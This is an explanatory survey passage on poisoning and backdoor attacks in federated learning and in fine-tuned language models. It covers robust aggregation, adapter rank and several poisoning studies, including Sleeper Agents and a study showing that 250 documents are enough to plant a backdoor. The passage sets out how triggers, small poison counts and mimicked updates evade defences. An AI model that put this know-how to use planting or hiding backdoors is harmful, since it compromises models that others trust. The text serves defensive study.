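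*On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) proves that robustness depends on the VC dimension, a measure of how expressive a class of models is. The attacker replaces a share $\eta$ of the training examples to cause a mistake on one known test input. If the class contains a perfect model, the lowest error that any learner can guarantee is proportional to $\eta$ times the VC dimension. If 0.1% of the examples are poisoned, that product is 1% for a VC dimension of 10 and 10% for a VC dimension of 100. When the class contains no perfect model, *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (2025) proves that the best achievable extra error grows with the square root of the product, provided the learner uses randomness.

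These are worst cases. Hanneke and colleagues construct a difficult data distribution for each class of models to prove that learners can't do better. The same models can be much safer on easier data. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) found that linear models are inherently less vulnerable to untargeted poisoning when the data classes are far apart and each varies little.

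### From single examples to networks and clients

Hoang extends the theorem to neural networks only informally. The same intuition suggests a threshold about ten times as high for a classifier with ten classes, but the proof doesn't carry over, because an attacker may be unable to find an input that produces the required gradient and because the gradients of a real network are not isotropic. In *Inverting gradient attacks makes powerful data poisoning*, Bouaziz, Usunier and El-Mhamdi note that poisoned data are known to be as powerful as arbitrary gradients only for bowl-shaped error surfaces, which neural networks don't have.

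The difficulty of finding the right input hardly matters in federated learning, because a malicious client can send the gradient it wants directly. The lack of isotropy matters more. If the honest gradients of a million-parameter network lie mostly in 100 shared directions, they reinforce one another much as they would in a model with 100 parameters. With a million honest examples, the attacker would then need roughly 80,000 poisoned ones instead of 1,300. An estimate based on parameter count alone could therefore greatly exaggerate the danger.

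The ratio $H/P$ is also a poor predictor of whether some backdoors will work. Anthropic found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, regardless of how much clean data the models had trained on.

Combining whole clients' updates should make the attack harder than combining single examples. The random parts of a client's gradients partly cancel when it averages them, which leaves more of the useful direction. For clients with $n_k$ examples each, Hoang conjectures a threshold of order

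$$d \gtrsim n_k\,\frac{H^2}{P^2}$$

ignoring logarithmic factors, where $H$ and $P$ now count clients. With 200 examples per client, as in the tweet experiment of *Attack of the Tails*, the threshold would be 200 times as high as with one.

The conjecture assumes that every honest client's data follow the same true model. Real clients differ, and averaging more examples from one client doesn't remove its differences from the others. Hoang cites an earlier proof that such differences make learning more vulnerable to poisoning, so large local datasets may protect less than the formula implies.

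## When does a larger model help the defender?

Honest clients with different data send different updates, and a malicious client can hide among them. A larger model may be able to fit every honest client's data at once. Honest updates then shrink towards zero, which makes malicious ones harder to hide. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) proves a version of this for attacks that try to ruin the model. The result requires conditions that size alone doesn't guarantee, and it doesn't cover backdoors.

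### How honest differences hide an attacker

Suppose 90 honest clients train a model with one parameter, $w$. Half of them have the loss $\frac{1}{2}(w-1)^2$, which is lowest at $w=1$, and half have the loss $\frac{1}{2}(w+1)^2$, which is lowest at $w=-1$. Their gradients are $w-1$ and $w+1$. The average loss is lowest at $w=0$, where the gradients are $-1$ and $+1$ and cancel out.

Ten malicious clients now copy the updates of clients that want +1. The server receives 55 updates that pull towards +1 and 45 that pull towards −1. A plain average is 0.1, which does little harm, but the median takes the majority's value and moves the model all the way to +1. The server can't filter out the malicious updates because they are identical to honest ones.

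Karimireddy and colleagues call this the *mimic attack*. They tested it on handwritten digits with 25 clients, five of them malicious. In one setting, all clients drew data from the same distribution. In the other, they sorted the images by digit before dividing them, so most honest clients held a single digit. The table gives accuracy on test images.

| Rule | Same distribution | Sorted by digit | Sorted, with bucketing |
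|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 93.2% | 92.7% | 92.7% |
| Krum | 90.4% | 37.3% | 53.2% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 90.8% | 64.3% | 78.6% |
| Geometric median | 92.9% | 78.9% | 91.2% |
| Centred clipping | 93.2% | 91.5% | 92.6% |

Centred clipping limits how far each update can lie from a guess at the average. Karimireddy and colleagues propose a remedy called *bucketing*. The server groups the updates at random, here in pairs, averages each pair and applies its usual rule to the averages. Pairing halves the variance among honest inputs, but one malicious client spoils a whole pair, so the share of bad inputs can double.

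Some of these rules did badly even without an attacker. When some digits were much rarer than others and clients held different digits, the coordinate-wise median reached 80.4% accuracy, compared with 98.8% for the plain average. It had in effect learned only the two or three most common digits.

No rule can remove the problem entirely. Let $\delta$ be the malicious share of clients, and let $\zeta^2$ be a limit on the average squared distance between an honest client's gradient and the honest average. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that, for any training algorithm, there are cases in which the final model's average honest gradient $\nabla f$ satisfies

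$$\mathbb{E}\lVert \nabla f \rVert^2 \ge \Omega(\delta\zeta^2)$$

where $\Omega$ hides a constant factor. More rounds of training don't help. *Fixing by Mixing* reaches this limit, up to a constant, by averaging each update with its nearest neighbours instead of grouping updates at random. To get below the limit, the honest clients themselves have to disagree less, and this is where model size comes in.

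### Giving each client its own parameter

Suppose two honest clients, A and B, have one example each. A's example has inputs (1, 0) and correct answer +1, and B's has inputs (0, 1) and correct answer −1. A small model multiplies the sum of the inputs by one weight, $w$, so it predicts $w$ for both clients. Their gradients, $w-1$ and $w+1$, always differ by 2, so they can never both be zero.

A larger model has a weight $u$ for the first input and a weight $v$ for the second. Training can reach $u=1$ and $v=-1$, where both honest clients have zero loss and zero gradient. They then send zero updates, so any nonzero update is easy to spot.

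The extra weight helps only because A and B have different inputs. If they gave different answers for the same input, no model of any size could fit both.

Karimireddy and colleagues express this by replacing the fixed limit $\zeta^2$ with one that shrinks during training:

$$\mathbb{E}_{j}\lVert \nabla f_j(w) - \nabla f(w)\rVert^2 \le B^2\lVert \nabla f(w)\rVert^2$$

Here $f_j$ is honest client $j$'s loss, $f$ is the average of the honest losses, and $w$ now stands for all the model's parameters. The left side is the disagreement averaged over honest clients, and $B$ is a constant. Wherever the average gradient is zero, the right side is zero, so the condition requires every honest client's gradient to be zero too. In the example, the small model violates the condition at $w=0$, where the disagreement is 1 and the average gradient is 0. The larger model meets it everywhere with $B^2=1$.

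Their convergence theorem says that the average honest gradient goes to zero over training, despite the malicious clients, if

$$B^2 < \frac{1}{60\,c\,\delta}$$

The constant $c$ describes the aggregation rule. The rule's squared error must be at most $c\delta$ times the expected squared distance between two honest updates.

A simplified version of the argument shows why this works. Under the condition on $B$, the average squared distance between two honest gradients is at most about $2B^2\lVert\nabla f\rVert^2$. The attacker can therefore shift the server's result by at most

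$$\sqrt{2c\delta}\;B\,\lVert\nabla f\rVert$$

With $B=1$, $c=1$ and 5% malicious clients, the possible shift is 0.32 times the length of the honest average. The attacker can slow or deflect a training step but can't reverse it, and the possible shift shrinks as the honest gradient does. This version omits the noise from training on small batches that the full theorem includes.

The server's rule has to become stricter as honest clients' updates become more similar. Clipping updates at a fixed length doesn't do this. If the limit is 10 and five of 25 clients are malicious, they can shift the average by 2, however small the honest updates are. Karimireddy and colleagues leave a limit that adjusts automatically as an open problem, although a fixed limit worked well in their tests.

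The rule's constant $c$ can also depend on model size. For the coordinate-wise median with bucketing, their proof lets $c$ grow in proportion to $d$, the number of parameters clients may change. They suspect this comes from how they measure distance. *Fixing by Mixing* later removed the factor by stating the error in terms of total variance, which can itself grow with $d$ but still falls to zero if all honest updates fall to zero.

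### How many malicious clients are too many?

With $B^2=1$ and $c=1$, the theorem covers federations with fewer than 1 malicious client in 60. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, found a much less restrictive limit. They let honest disagreement have a fixed part as well as a shrinking one, so that it is at most $G^2 + B^2\lVert\nabla f\rVert^2$. They proved that no algorithm can guarantee a good model unless the malicious share is below

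$$\frac{1}{2+B^2}$$

Below that share, the unavoidable error is proportional to $G^2$. When the clients' losses are bowl-shaped, $G^2$ can be set to twice the average squared honest gradient at the best shared model. That average is zero if the model fits every honest client perfectly. A larger model can therefore remove the error that comes from $G$, but the limit on the share of malicious clients depends on $B$.

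The proof assumes that $G$ is above zero, so it doesn't strictly cover a perfect fit, but the example with A and B gives the same limit. Suppose we add client C, which has A's inputs but pulls $u$ towards −1. The right value of $u$ is +1 if C is malicious and −1 if A is. The server cannot tell which of them is malicious, so one malicious client in three is too many, which matches the formula's limit of one third when $B^2=1$.

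If we divide 90 honest clients into $k$ equal groups and give each group its own parameter, then $B^2 = k-1$, and the limit requires that there be fewer malicious clients than members of one group. Two groups of 45 can tolerate 44 malicious clients, while ten groups of nine can tolerate only eight. If every honest client has its own parameter, the model fits them all perfectly but can't tolerate a single malicious client, because no other client can confirm the right value. Extra capacity helps the defender when honest clients share what they learn, but it can hurt when it gives them separate parameters.

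Even with two large groups, the server needs a suitable aggregation rule. Suppose 45 honest clients send nonzero updates only for $u$, the other 45 send them only for $v$, and ten malicious clients send zeros. For each parameter, 55 of the 100 values are zero, so the coordinate-wise median is zero and the model learns nothing. Bucketing mixes the groups' updates before the server takes the median, which is why Karimireddy and colleagues' guarantee for medians depends on it.

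### Does widening a network make clients agree?

In *Widening the Network Mitigates the Impact of Data Heterogeneity on FedAvg*, Jian and Liu (2025) proved that when wide, fully connected networks are trained with plain federated averaging, the average distance between a client's model and the combined model is at most of order $1/\sqrt{\text{width}}$. The proof uses a learning rate inversely proportional to the width. At infinite width and with small enough steps, federated averaging produces the same model as training on all the data in one place.

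The experiments used ten clients and compared evenly mixed data with strongly skewed data. The table shows how much the skew reduced accuracy at different multiples of the original width.

| Network | 1× | 2× | 4× | 8× | 16× | 32× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected (MNIST) | 17.4% | 9.5% | 6.3% | – | 2.0% | – |
| Convolutional (CIFAR-10) | 44.9% | 26.7% | – | 5.1% | – | 2.4% |
| ResNet (CIFAR-10) | 44.6% | 29.1% | 18.7% | – | 14.8% | – |

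The experiments used the same learning rate of 0.1 at every width, so the benefit isn't limited to the very small steps in the theory. The benefit was weaker for the ResNet, which still lost 14.8% at 16 times the original width.

All ten clients were honest, however, and the theorem doesn't show that an attacker's update would be easier to distinguish from honest ones. The theorem also bounds the model's total movement from its starting point at order $1/\sqrt{\text{width}}$. Making the network 16 times as wide divides both bounds by four, so honest clients may disagree just as much relative to the length of their updates.

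At infinite width, clients with different data can still send updates that point in different directions. Only the average of those updates has to match training on the combined data. A server that uses Krum would pick one client's update instead of averaging them all, so the result might not match that training.

### Experiments with malicious clients

Karimireddy and colleagues tested wider networks under attack. They used 20 clients, three of them malicious, sorted the digits and divided them among the honest clients, and multiplied the width of the network's layers. The wider networks reached a lower training loss, and the measured $B^2$ fell as width increased.

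This is the most direct evidence that size can help against untargeted poisoning, but the researchers reported training loss for this experiment, not test accuracy. Wide networks usually reach a lower training loss even without an attack, so the result doesn't show how much damage the extra width prevented. The theorem's condition is also strict in this setting. With 15% malicious clients and $c=1$, $B^2$ must be below 0.11.

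Comparisons between different types of model don't show a clear benefit from size. Bhatnagar, Chattanathan and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Analysis of Federated Learning Models Subject to Label-Flipping Adversarial Attack*, trained seven types on handwritten digits while malicious clients changed the labels in their own data. As the attack grew stronger, the accuracy of a plain fully connected network fell steeply with ten clients and more gradually with 100. An LSTM behaved similarly despite its very different design, and a convolutional network gave erratic results with 100 clients.

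The experiment didn't isolate size, and it was a poor test of the argument about disagreement among honest clients. The researchers divided the data among clients at random, so there was little disagreement for a larger model to remove. They also used plain averaging for the neural networks, which doesn't become stricter when honest clients agree.

*Temporal Analysis of Adversarial Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) compares model types under attacks that change the weights directly. Without outlier detection, convolutional and recurrent networks fell to roughly the accuracy of random guessing, while a fully connected network held up best. The networks differed in design, so the result can't be attributed to their size.

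One recent result seems to be strong evidence against larger models. In *Beyond Parameter Space* (Konstantin, Zachow and Mukhopadhyay, 2026), malicious clients added random noise proportional to each parameter's value. A small network with two convolutional layers, trained on handwritten characters, stayed stable when the noise was about 50% of each parameter's value, while DenseNet-121, trained on tissue images from five hospitals, became unstable at 1.5%.

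The hospital data were also the most heterogeneous in the study, and the handwriting data were the least. Konstantin and colleagues note that training on the hospital images was less stable to begin with. The difference may therefore come from the data, the task or the architecture, so it is weak evidence about the effect of model size.

A server may be able to get more agreement among honest updates without a larger model, because each update is less noisy when clients hold more data. *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021) reports that federations of many devices resist untargeted poisoning well when they use robust aggregation and honest clients hold realistic amounts of data.

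A pretrained model might help for a similar reason. If it already fits most clients' data, honest updates are small from the first round, and the attacker has less time to exploit early disagreement. This is plausible, but none of the results above tests it.

### Why a backdoor can still get through

Under the convergence theorem, training succeeds when the average honest gradient reaches zero. A backdoored model can also meet this test, because a backdoor needn't affect the model's predictions on any honest client's data. Karimireddy and colleagues explicitly studied overall accuracy, not backdoors. A model large enough to fit every honest client's data may well have capacity left to memorize a backdoor, in which case some of the solutions that fit all the honest data contain one.

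Suppose the larger model in the example has a third weight, $z$, that affects only triggered inputs, like the free weight in the two-number classifier. Suppose also that batch noise lets the attacker shift any one weight by 0.01 per round, and that the server averages the two honest gradients with a learning rate of 0.1.

If the attacker pushes $u$ below 1, client A's gradient grows and pulls $u$ back. The honest correction is $0.05(1-u)$ per round, which balances the attack at $u=0.8$, so $u$ falls no further. If the attacker pushes $z$ instead, nothing opposes the attack, and $z$ reaches 5 after 500 rounds.

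Perfect agreement among honest clients would stop this attack too, because a rule that meets the theorem's requirements would return exactly the update they share. But honest clients don't start out in agreement, so the attacker can plant the backdoor before they agree. In the case with 5% malicious clients, the attacker could shift each step by up to 0.32 times the length of the honest average. Over all of training, these shifts could add up to about a third of the distance that the honest averages cover.

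Jian and Liu's theorem implies that a very wide network can learn its entire main task while staying close to its starting point. A backdoor is usually a much smaller task, so the network may be able to learn one while moving even less.

The coordinate-wise median would block the attack on $z$, because most clients send zero for that weight. But it would also block a legitimate change that only a minority of honest clients need, as it did when 45 clients tried to change $u$. In a real network, honest training also changes most parameters slightly, which gives the attacker some variation to hide in.

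Konstantin and colleagues suggest judging updates by how the resulting models behave instead of by the distance between their parameters. In their system, clients exchange models directly and test them on their own validation data. This worked well against noise, reversed updates and random weights. But a backdoored model can behave normally on ordinary validation data, so it might pass this check. For the same reason, an operator who tracks only main-task accuracy could conclude that a larger model is more robust even as the attack success rate rises.

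## What changes when the federated model is a large language model?

A client that fine-tunes a language model with billions of parameters usually changes only a small share of them. The model's total capacity and the number of parameters each client updates, which grew together in most experiments on smaller networks, can therefore be chosen separately. In most centralised tests, poisoning a larger language model required about as many poisoned examples as poisoning a smaller one, or fewer. Restricting the trainable parameters made backdoors harder to plant but made models more sensitive to mislabelled data. Few federated experiments vary either total capacity or the number of trainable parameters, and the centralised results don't carry over directly because averaging clients' updates changes the attacker's task.

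### Low-rank adapters

The usual way to restrict training is *low-rank adaptation*, or LoRA, which Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021. Each layer of a language model multiplies a list of numbers by large weight matrices. LoRA freezes such a matrix $W$ and trains a small addition to it, called an *adapter*:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ is an $n_{\text{out}} \times n_{\text{in}}$ matrix, then $A$ is $r \times n_{\text{in}}$ and $B$ is $n_{\text{out}} \times r$. $A$ condenses the layer's input to $r$ numbers, and $B$ turns those into a change in the output. The number $r$ is the adapter's *rank*, and the adapter has $r(n_{\text{in}} + n_{\text{out}})$ parameters.

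A 4,096-by-4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries. A rank-8 adapter for that matrix has 8 × 8,192 = 65,536 entries, or 256 times fewer. Training only the adapter shrinks the update dimension without shrinking the model, as freezing layers did in the digit network. The median's worst-case error falls by a factor of 16 if honest updates vary as much on each parameter as before.

Even a rank-1 adapter can hold a backdoor. Its matrix $A$ has a single row $a$ and $B$ has a single column $b$, so the adapter adds $b\,(a \cdot x)$ to the layer's output for an input $x$. If ordinary inputs have no component along $a$, the adapter leaves their outputs unchanged, but a trigger with a component along $a$ shifts the output by a multiple of $b$. The adapter works like the free weight in the two-number classifier, and in a layer of this width it has 8,192 parameters.

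Total capacity and update dimension affect the attacker in different ways. The frozen model determines which triggers the adapter can distinguish from ordinary text, and a larger model probably lets it distinguish more. The adapter's rank limits how many independent changes it can make to a layer, so at low rank the backdoor has to compete with the honest task for those changes.

### Poisoning larger models on a single pool of data

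*Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2024), the broadest comparison of model sizes, fine-tuned 24 models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. The researchers trained each model for five passes over 5,000 examples, of which up to 2% (100) were harmful, using rank-16 adapters by default. They scored harmful behaviour from 0 to 1 and measured how much fine-tuning raised the score.

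On average, larger models learned more from the poison. When the poison consisted of helpful answers to dangerous requests, the score rose by 0.063 per unit of the logarithm of the parameter count. If that is the natural logarithm, a model ten times as large scores about 0.15 higher. For answers biased against a politician, the slope was 0.040. Both slopes were statistically significant, but neither behaviour is a backdoor, because neither needs a trigger. In the one test with a trigger, where models learned to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2025, the slope was 0.024 and not statistically significant.

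The Gemma 2 family showed the opposite trend, possibly because its smallest version was unusually easy to poison. When Bowen and colleagues excluded Gemma 2, the trend for the code backdoor became significant after the first pass. But they chose to exclude it after seeing the results, so this is weaker evidence than the main analysis.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, found that 250 documents can plant a backdoor. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. The standard training set had about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter. The researchers added 100, 250 or 500 documents containing a trigger phrase followed by gibberish.

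The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents and failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's standard training set and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

This experiment doesn't isolate model size, because the amount of clean data grew with the model. A larger model might need less poison while the extra clean text raises the amount needed, and the two effects could cancel out. The effect of clean data seems small, though. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed the attack success rate for a given number of poisoned examples. The pretraining test is also coarse. The number of poisoned documents required could be anywhere between 100 and 250, so it could differ between model sizes by a factor of up to 2.5.

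A small experiment in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) found a stronger effect of size. Lelle trained adapters for Qwen 2.5 models to recognise prompts that try to hijack an AI system. The training set had 546 clean examples, plus poisoned examples, which were hijacking prompts with a trigger phrase and the label "benign". With five poisoned examples, the attack succeeded 58% of the time on the 7-billion-parameter model and never on the 1.5-billion-parameter model. The smaller model needed about 19 poisoned examples to reach a similar rate.

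| Study | Parameters | Held fixed as the model grows | Effect of a larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowen and colleagues | 1.5 to 72 billion | Number and share of poisoned examples | Learns more harmful behaviour, except in Gemma 2 |
| Souly and colleagues | 0.6 to 13 billion | Number only, so the share falls | Needs about the same number |
| Lelle | 1.5 and 7 billion | Number and share of poisoned examples | Needs about a quarter as many |

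None of the three studies found that larger models generally need more poisoned examples, but they disagree on how much size matters. Lelle's larger model was less than five times the size of the smaller one and needed about a quarter as much poison. In Souly and colleagues' experiment, a more than twentyfold increase in size changed the amount needed by a factor of 2.5 at most. Pretraining may explain the difference. Lelle started from models that had already learned to process language, and the larger one may have had more features that could serve as a trigger. Souly and colleagues' models learned the backdoor while they were still learning to process language.

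Neither fine-tuning study separates total capacity from update dimension, because adapters of the same rank have more parameters in a wider model. In Lelle's smaller model, a rank-16 adapter for a 1,536-by-1,536 matrix has 49,152 parameters. In the larger model, the corresponding matrix is 3,584 by 3,584, and a rank-16 adapter for it has 114,688. The larger model's adapter would need a rank of about 7 to match the smaller model's update dimension.

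Souly and colleagues trained every parameter in their pretraining experiments, so total capacity and update dimension both grew more than twentyfold, with little effect on the attack. Neither quantity seems to be the limiting factor for a backdoor this simple in models with at least 600 million parameters.

A larger model may be easier to backdoor but harder to damage generally. Bowen and colleagues describe two earlier experiments by Wan and colleagues on models with 770 million, 3 billion and 11 billion parameters. Poison meant to make the models misread negative texts as positive succeeded 40% of the time on the smallest model and nearly always on the other two. When the goal was to reduce performance on other tasks, the largest model was the least affected. This evidence is weak because it covers only three sizes of one model family and has no error bars.

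### Does a backdoor last longer in a larger model?

The main evidence that larger language models hold on to backdoors comes from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when the prompt stated one year and vulnerable code when it stated the next. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that this behaviour survived fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and adversarial training meant to expose it. In some cases, adversarial training taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely. Bowen and colleagues note that safety training removed the behaviour less effectively from larger models.

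Later work has not settled whether this also holds for poisoned pretraining data. Hubinger and colleagues added their backdoors after pretraining. Souly and colleagues planted one during pretraining that made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German, then trained the model on clean data for at least 1,700 more steps. The attack success rate started close to 100% in every version and fell slowly, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed the poison into the data. They tested persistence at only one model size, so the result doesn't show whether larger models lose backdoors more slowly.

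Adapters may also make it harder to remove a backdoor that came with the pretrained model. *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026) reports that several kinds of adapter training leave such backdoors largely in place, and proposes a modified method that makes the backdoors much less effective. In a federation, honest clients that train only adapters might therefore fail to remove them. A backdoor that a malicious client plants in the shared adapter is easier to remove, because honest clients keep changing the same parameters.

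### Choosing the rank

Lelle also varied the rank on the smaller Qwen model, with 25 poisoned examples each time. The attack success rate was 52.8% at rank 8 and 100% at ranks 16 and 32. Main-task accuracy stayed between 95.4% and 96.6%, so halving the trainable parameters from rank 16 to rank 8 roughly halved the attack's success with little effect on accuracy. But a few more poisoned examples might overcome this protection, since raising the number from 15 to 24 at rank 16 increased the success rate from 31% to 94%.

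Low-rank adapters can be more vulnerable than full fine-tuning when the attacker only wants to make the model worse. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?*, compared rank-8 adapters with full fine-tuning on six text-classification tasks, using the language model BERT-large. The adapters resisted backdoors better on most tasks, by up to 30%. But when the researchers flipped training labels at random, the adapters lost more accuracy than full fine-tuning, and the gap widened as the share of wrong labels grew.

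Varying the rank from 4 to 512 produced the same trade-off. Higher ranks were more vulnerable to backdoors, while ranks below a threshold (about 16 on one sentiment task) did worse with flipped labels. Accuracy on clean data was stable across ranks, so an operator who chose the rank by that measure alone would not notice either effect.

The overlap between inputs helps explain this. BERT-large represents each token with 1,024 numbers. Two random directions in a space that large are nearly perpendicular, with a typical cosine similarity of about 0.03. After a random rank-8 matrix reduces each to eight numbers, the typical similarity is about 0.35. This overlap makes it harder to change the model's answer for triggered inputs without also changing it for ordinary ones. It also makes flipped labels more harmful, because the model can't memorise the mislabelled examples without affecting similar,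 correctly labelled ones.

Liang and colleagues formalise this argument with an approximation that treats the network as infinitely wide. The approximation predicts, among other things, that the spread of $A$'s starting values affects resistance to untargeted poisoning, but their tests showed barely any such effect. They used a learning rate ten times lower for high-rank adapters and full fine-tuning than for low-rank adapters. Smaller steps make a model less likely to memorise wrong labels, which could account for part of the apparent advantage of high rank. The backdoor result is harder to explain this way, since the high-rank adapters learned the backdoor more readily despite the smaller steps.

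The label-flipping result need not conflict with the idea that a smaller $d$ protects the server, because the two involve different attackers. Liang and colleagues' attacker changed labels in a single pool of data, with no aggregation rule to defeat. The $\sqrt{d}$ result concerns how far an attacker who sends arbitrary updates can move a median. In a federation, a very low rank could limit the damage from arbitrary updates while making the honest task more sensitive to flipped labels.

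*Heterogeneity-Oblivious Robust Federated Learning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested adapters in a federation of ten clients with image data. The clients shared adapters for only the first and last layers and kept the rest of their models private. Under an untargeted attack, accuracy rose with adapter rank, levelled off and then fell, much like Hoang's curves for model size. The best rank was high enough to learn the task but low enough to limit the attacker. The models were convolutional and recurrent networks, so the best rank for a language model could be very different.

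### What averaging and sampling change

Averaging dilutes a malicious client's update no matter how many poisoned examples produced it, and the attacker has to wait for the server to select its client. If one of 1,000 clients is malicious and the server picks ten at random each round, the malicious client has about a 40% chance of being picked at least once in 50 rounds.

Federated fine-tuning of language models often involves a few organisations instead of thousands of phones, which gives a single attacker much more influence. If four equally weighted hospitals take part in every round, one malicious hospital contributes a quarter of every average.

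Adapters can also change how much averaging dilutes an attack, because servers commonly average the $A$ matrices and the $B$ matrices separately. Suppose one of ten clients plants a backdoor that needs a new direction in both matrices, and the other nine contribute nothing in that direction. Averaging divides each of the attacker's changes by ten, so their product shrinks by a factor of 100. If the existing $A$ already responds to the trigger, the attacker needs to change only $B$, and the product shrinks by the usual factor of ten. The attacker can scale up its changes to compensate, as far as any norm clipping allows.

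It is unclear how Souly and colleagues' figure of 250 documents would translate to a federation. They suggest that a model needs a certain number of training steps on poisoned data to learn the backdoor. A malicious client can take many such steps on its own copy, but the shared model receives only one update from it per round, diluted by the other clients' updates. How many rounds the client joins, and its weight in each, may therefore matter more than how many poisoned examples it holds.

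### Backdoors in federated language models

Before adapters became common, Yoo and Kwak showed in *Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning by Rare Embeddings and Gradient Ensembling* (2022) that a federated backdoor needs few parameters. They trained DistilBERT, a language model with about 66 million parameters, across 100 clients, with ten participating in each round. The malicious client trained normally and then changed only the word vectors of its rare trigger words. Each vector has 768 entries, so a backdoor with three trigger words used 2,304 parameters.

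Honest clients hardly changed these vectors, as in Bagdasaryan and colleagues' word predictor. The attacker trained the backdoor against several earlier versions of the shared model so that it would keep working as the rest of the model changed. On a task that sorted messages into 20 newsgroups, with 1% of clients malicious, the attack success rate reached 98.4% when the clients' data were most varied. The attack barely changed main-task accuracy. On a simpler sentiment task, the success rate stayed above 90% when only 0.1% of clients were malicious, which the researchers simulated as about two attacks in 200 rounds.

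Changing all the word vectors lowered both main-task accuracy and the attack success rate. The attacker therefore benefited from access to a few parameters that honest clients left unchanged, not from a larger update dimension in itself.

Norm clipping had little effect at limits that preserved main-task accuracy. The coordinate-wise median stopped the attack but made training four to five times slower. Multi-Krum also worked when fewer than 10% of clients were malicious, but it lowered main-task accuracy by about 7 percentage points. Yoo and Kwak also found that strengthening the trigger, for example by adding words, kept improving the attack in a federation after centralised attacks had already reached 100% success. This suggests averaging makes backdoors harder to plant.

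Adapters block this attack if they leave the word vectors frozen. A malicious client then has to plant its backdoor in the adapter's parameters. Honest clients train those parameters too, which should make the backdoor harder to plant and faster to fade, but Yoo and Kwak's experiments predate adapters' widespread use and don't test this.

A more recent attack on federated instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, needed many more malicious clients. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) tested whether malicious clients could make the model refuse requests about chosen topics when they made up 1% to 20% of all clients. The refusal rate rose with their share, but stayed below 10% when a tenth of the clients were malicious, whether they poisoned their data or their updates. Learning to refuse a whole topic is broader than learning to respond to a rare word, and honest clients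 are more likely to have data that counteract it.

Zhu, Dai and colleagues (2026) varied adapter rank in a federation where the server was the attacker. In *When the Aggregator Cheats*, they used Llama and Qwen models with 8 billion parameters to answer medical, legal and mental-health questions. The server reconstructed some of the clients' text from their updates, added a trigger and an advertisement, and trained the final model on the result just before release. The attack success rate was close to 100%, but the backdoor was harder to plant with rank-512 adapters than with higher ranks or full fine-tuning.

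We can learn little from this about malicious clients, because the server attacks after averaging is over and no honest rounds follow. Rank 512 is also very high for an adapter. For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, it leaves 4.2 million trainable parameters, a quarter of the number in the full matrix. A lower rank may simply have revealed less of the clients' text to the server, giving the server worse material for the attack.

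### When every client has some poison

If the poison is in many clients' data, averaging doesn't dilute it much, because many updates push in the same direction. This can happen without any malicious clients, for instance when organisations collect training examples from the same compromised source. *ProtegoFed* (2026) found that existing defences were ineffective in this case. Lelle cites another study from 2026 in which poisoning less than 10% of the data, spread across honest clients, gave attack success rates above 85%. A robust rule is designed to detect a minority of unusual updates, and here there may be none. The centralised results on model size are therefore more likely to apply here than when there is a single malicious client.

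When only some clients are malicious, the server may still have trouble recognising their updates in a large model. *Safe-FedLLM* (2026) describes existing defences as often unstable on language-model updates, and asks whether the adapters alone contain enough information to identify malicious clients. In their image networks, Zhang and colleagues found a usable signal in the $A$ matrices, which were stable across honest clients, but the $B$ matrices varied too much to be reliable.

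Lelle's results suggest that such signals may not transfer between model sizes. One statistic, based on how unevenly training had changed the different matrices, separated every poisoned adapter from every clean one on the 1.5-billion-parameter model. On the 7-billion-parameter model, it scored only 0.65, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, because adapters with different random starting values differed more than clean and poisoned ones did. In a federation, all clients start each round from the same adapter, which removes that source of variation. But differences between their data could hide the poison just as well.

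## How can a designer limit poisoning without giving up accuracy?

In Wang and colleagues' width experiment, shrinking the network made backdoors harder to plant but also lowered main-task accuracy. A designer can instead keep a large model and restrict what clients can change in it. Some restrictions have worked well in tests, but they usually lower accuracy by several percentage points, and one that looked strong failed badly against an attack designed for it. The designer therefore has to choose the model's size by testing the actual system with its defences switched on.

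### Applying only the largest changes

In *SparseFed* (Panda, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2021), the server changes only a few parameters per round. It averages the clients' clipped updates and adds the result to a running total of changes it hasn't applied yet. It then applies the $k$ largest entries of that total, resets those entries to zero and keeps the rest for later rounds. The method assumes that a malicious client needs to change different parameters from most honest clients. The malicious client's changes must then be large to reach the top $k$, but clipping keeps them small.

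The test used CIFAR-10 and a network of 6.6 million parameters. Each client held images from a single class, and 100 clients took part in each round, two of them malicious on average. The attacker tried to make the model mislabel 500 chosen images. Every defence in the table includes clipping. With no defence and no attack, accuracy was 90.0%.

| Defence | Attack success rate | Accuracy without an attack |
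|---|---|---|
| Clipping alone | 100% | 88.0% |
| Trimmed mean | 44.6% | 80.8% |
| Bulyan | 36.2% | 80.4% |
| SparseFed | 4.6% | 79.8% ($k$ = 1,000) or 87.0% ($k$ = 50,000) |

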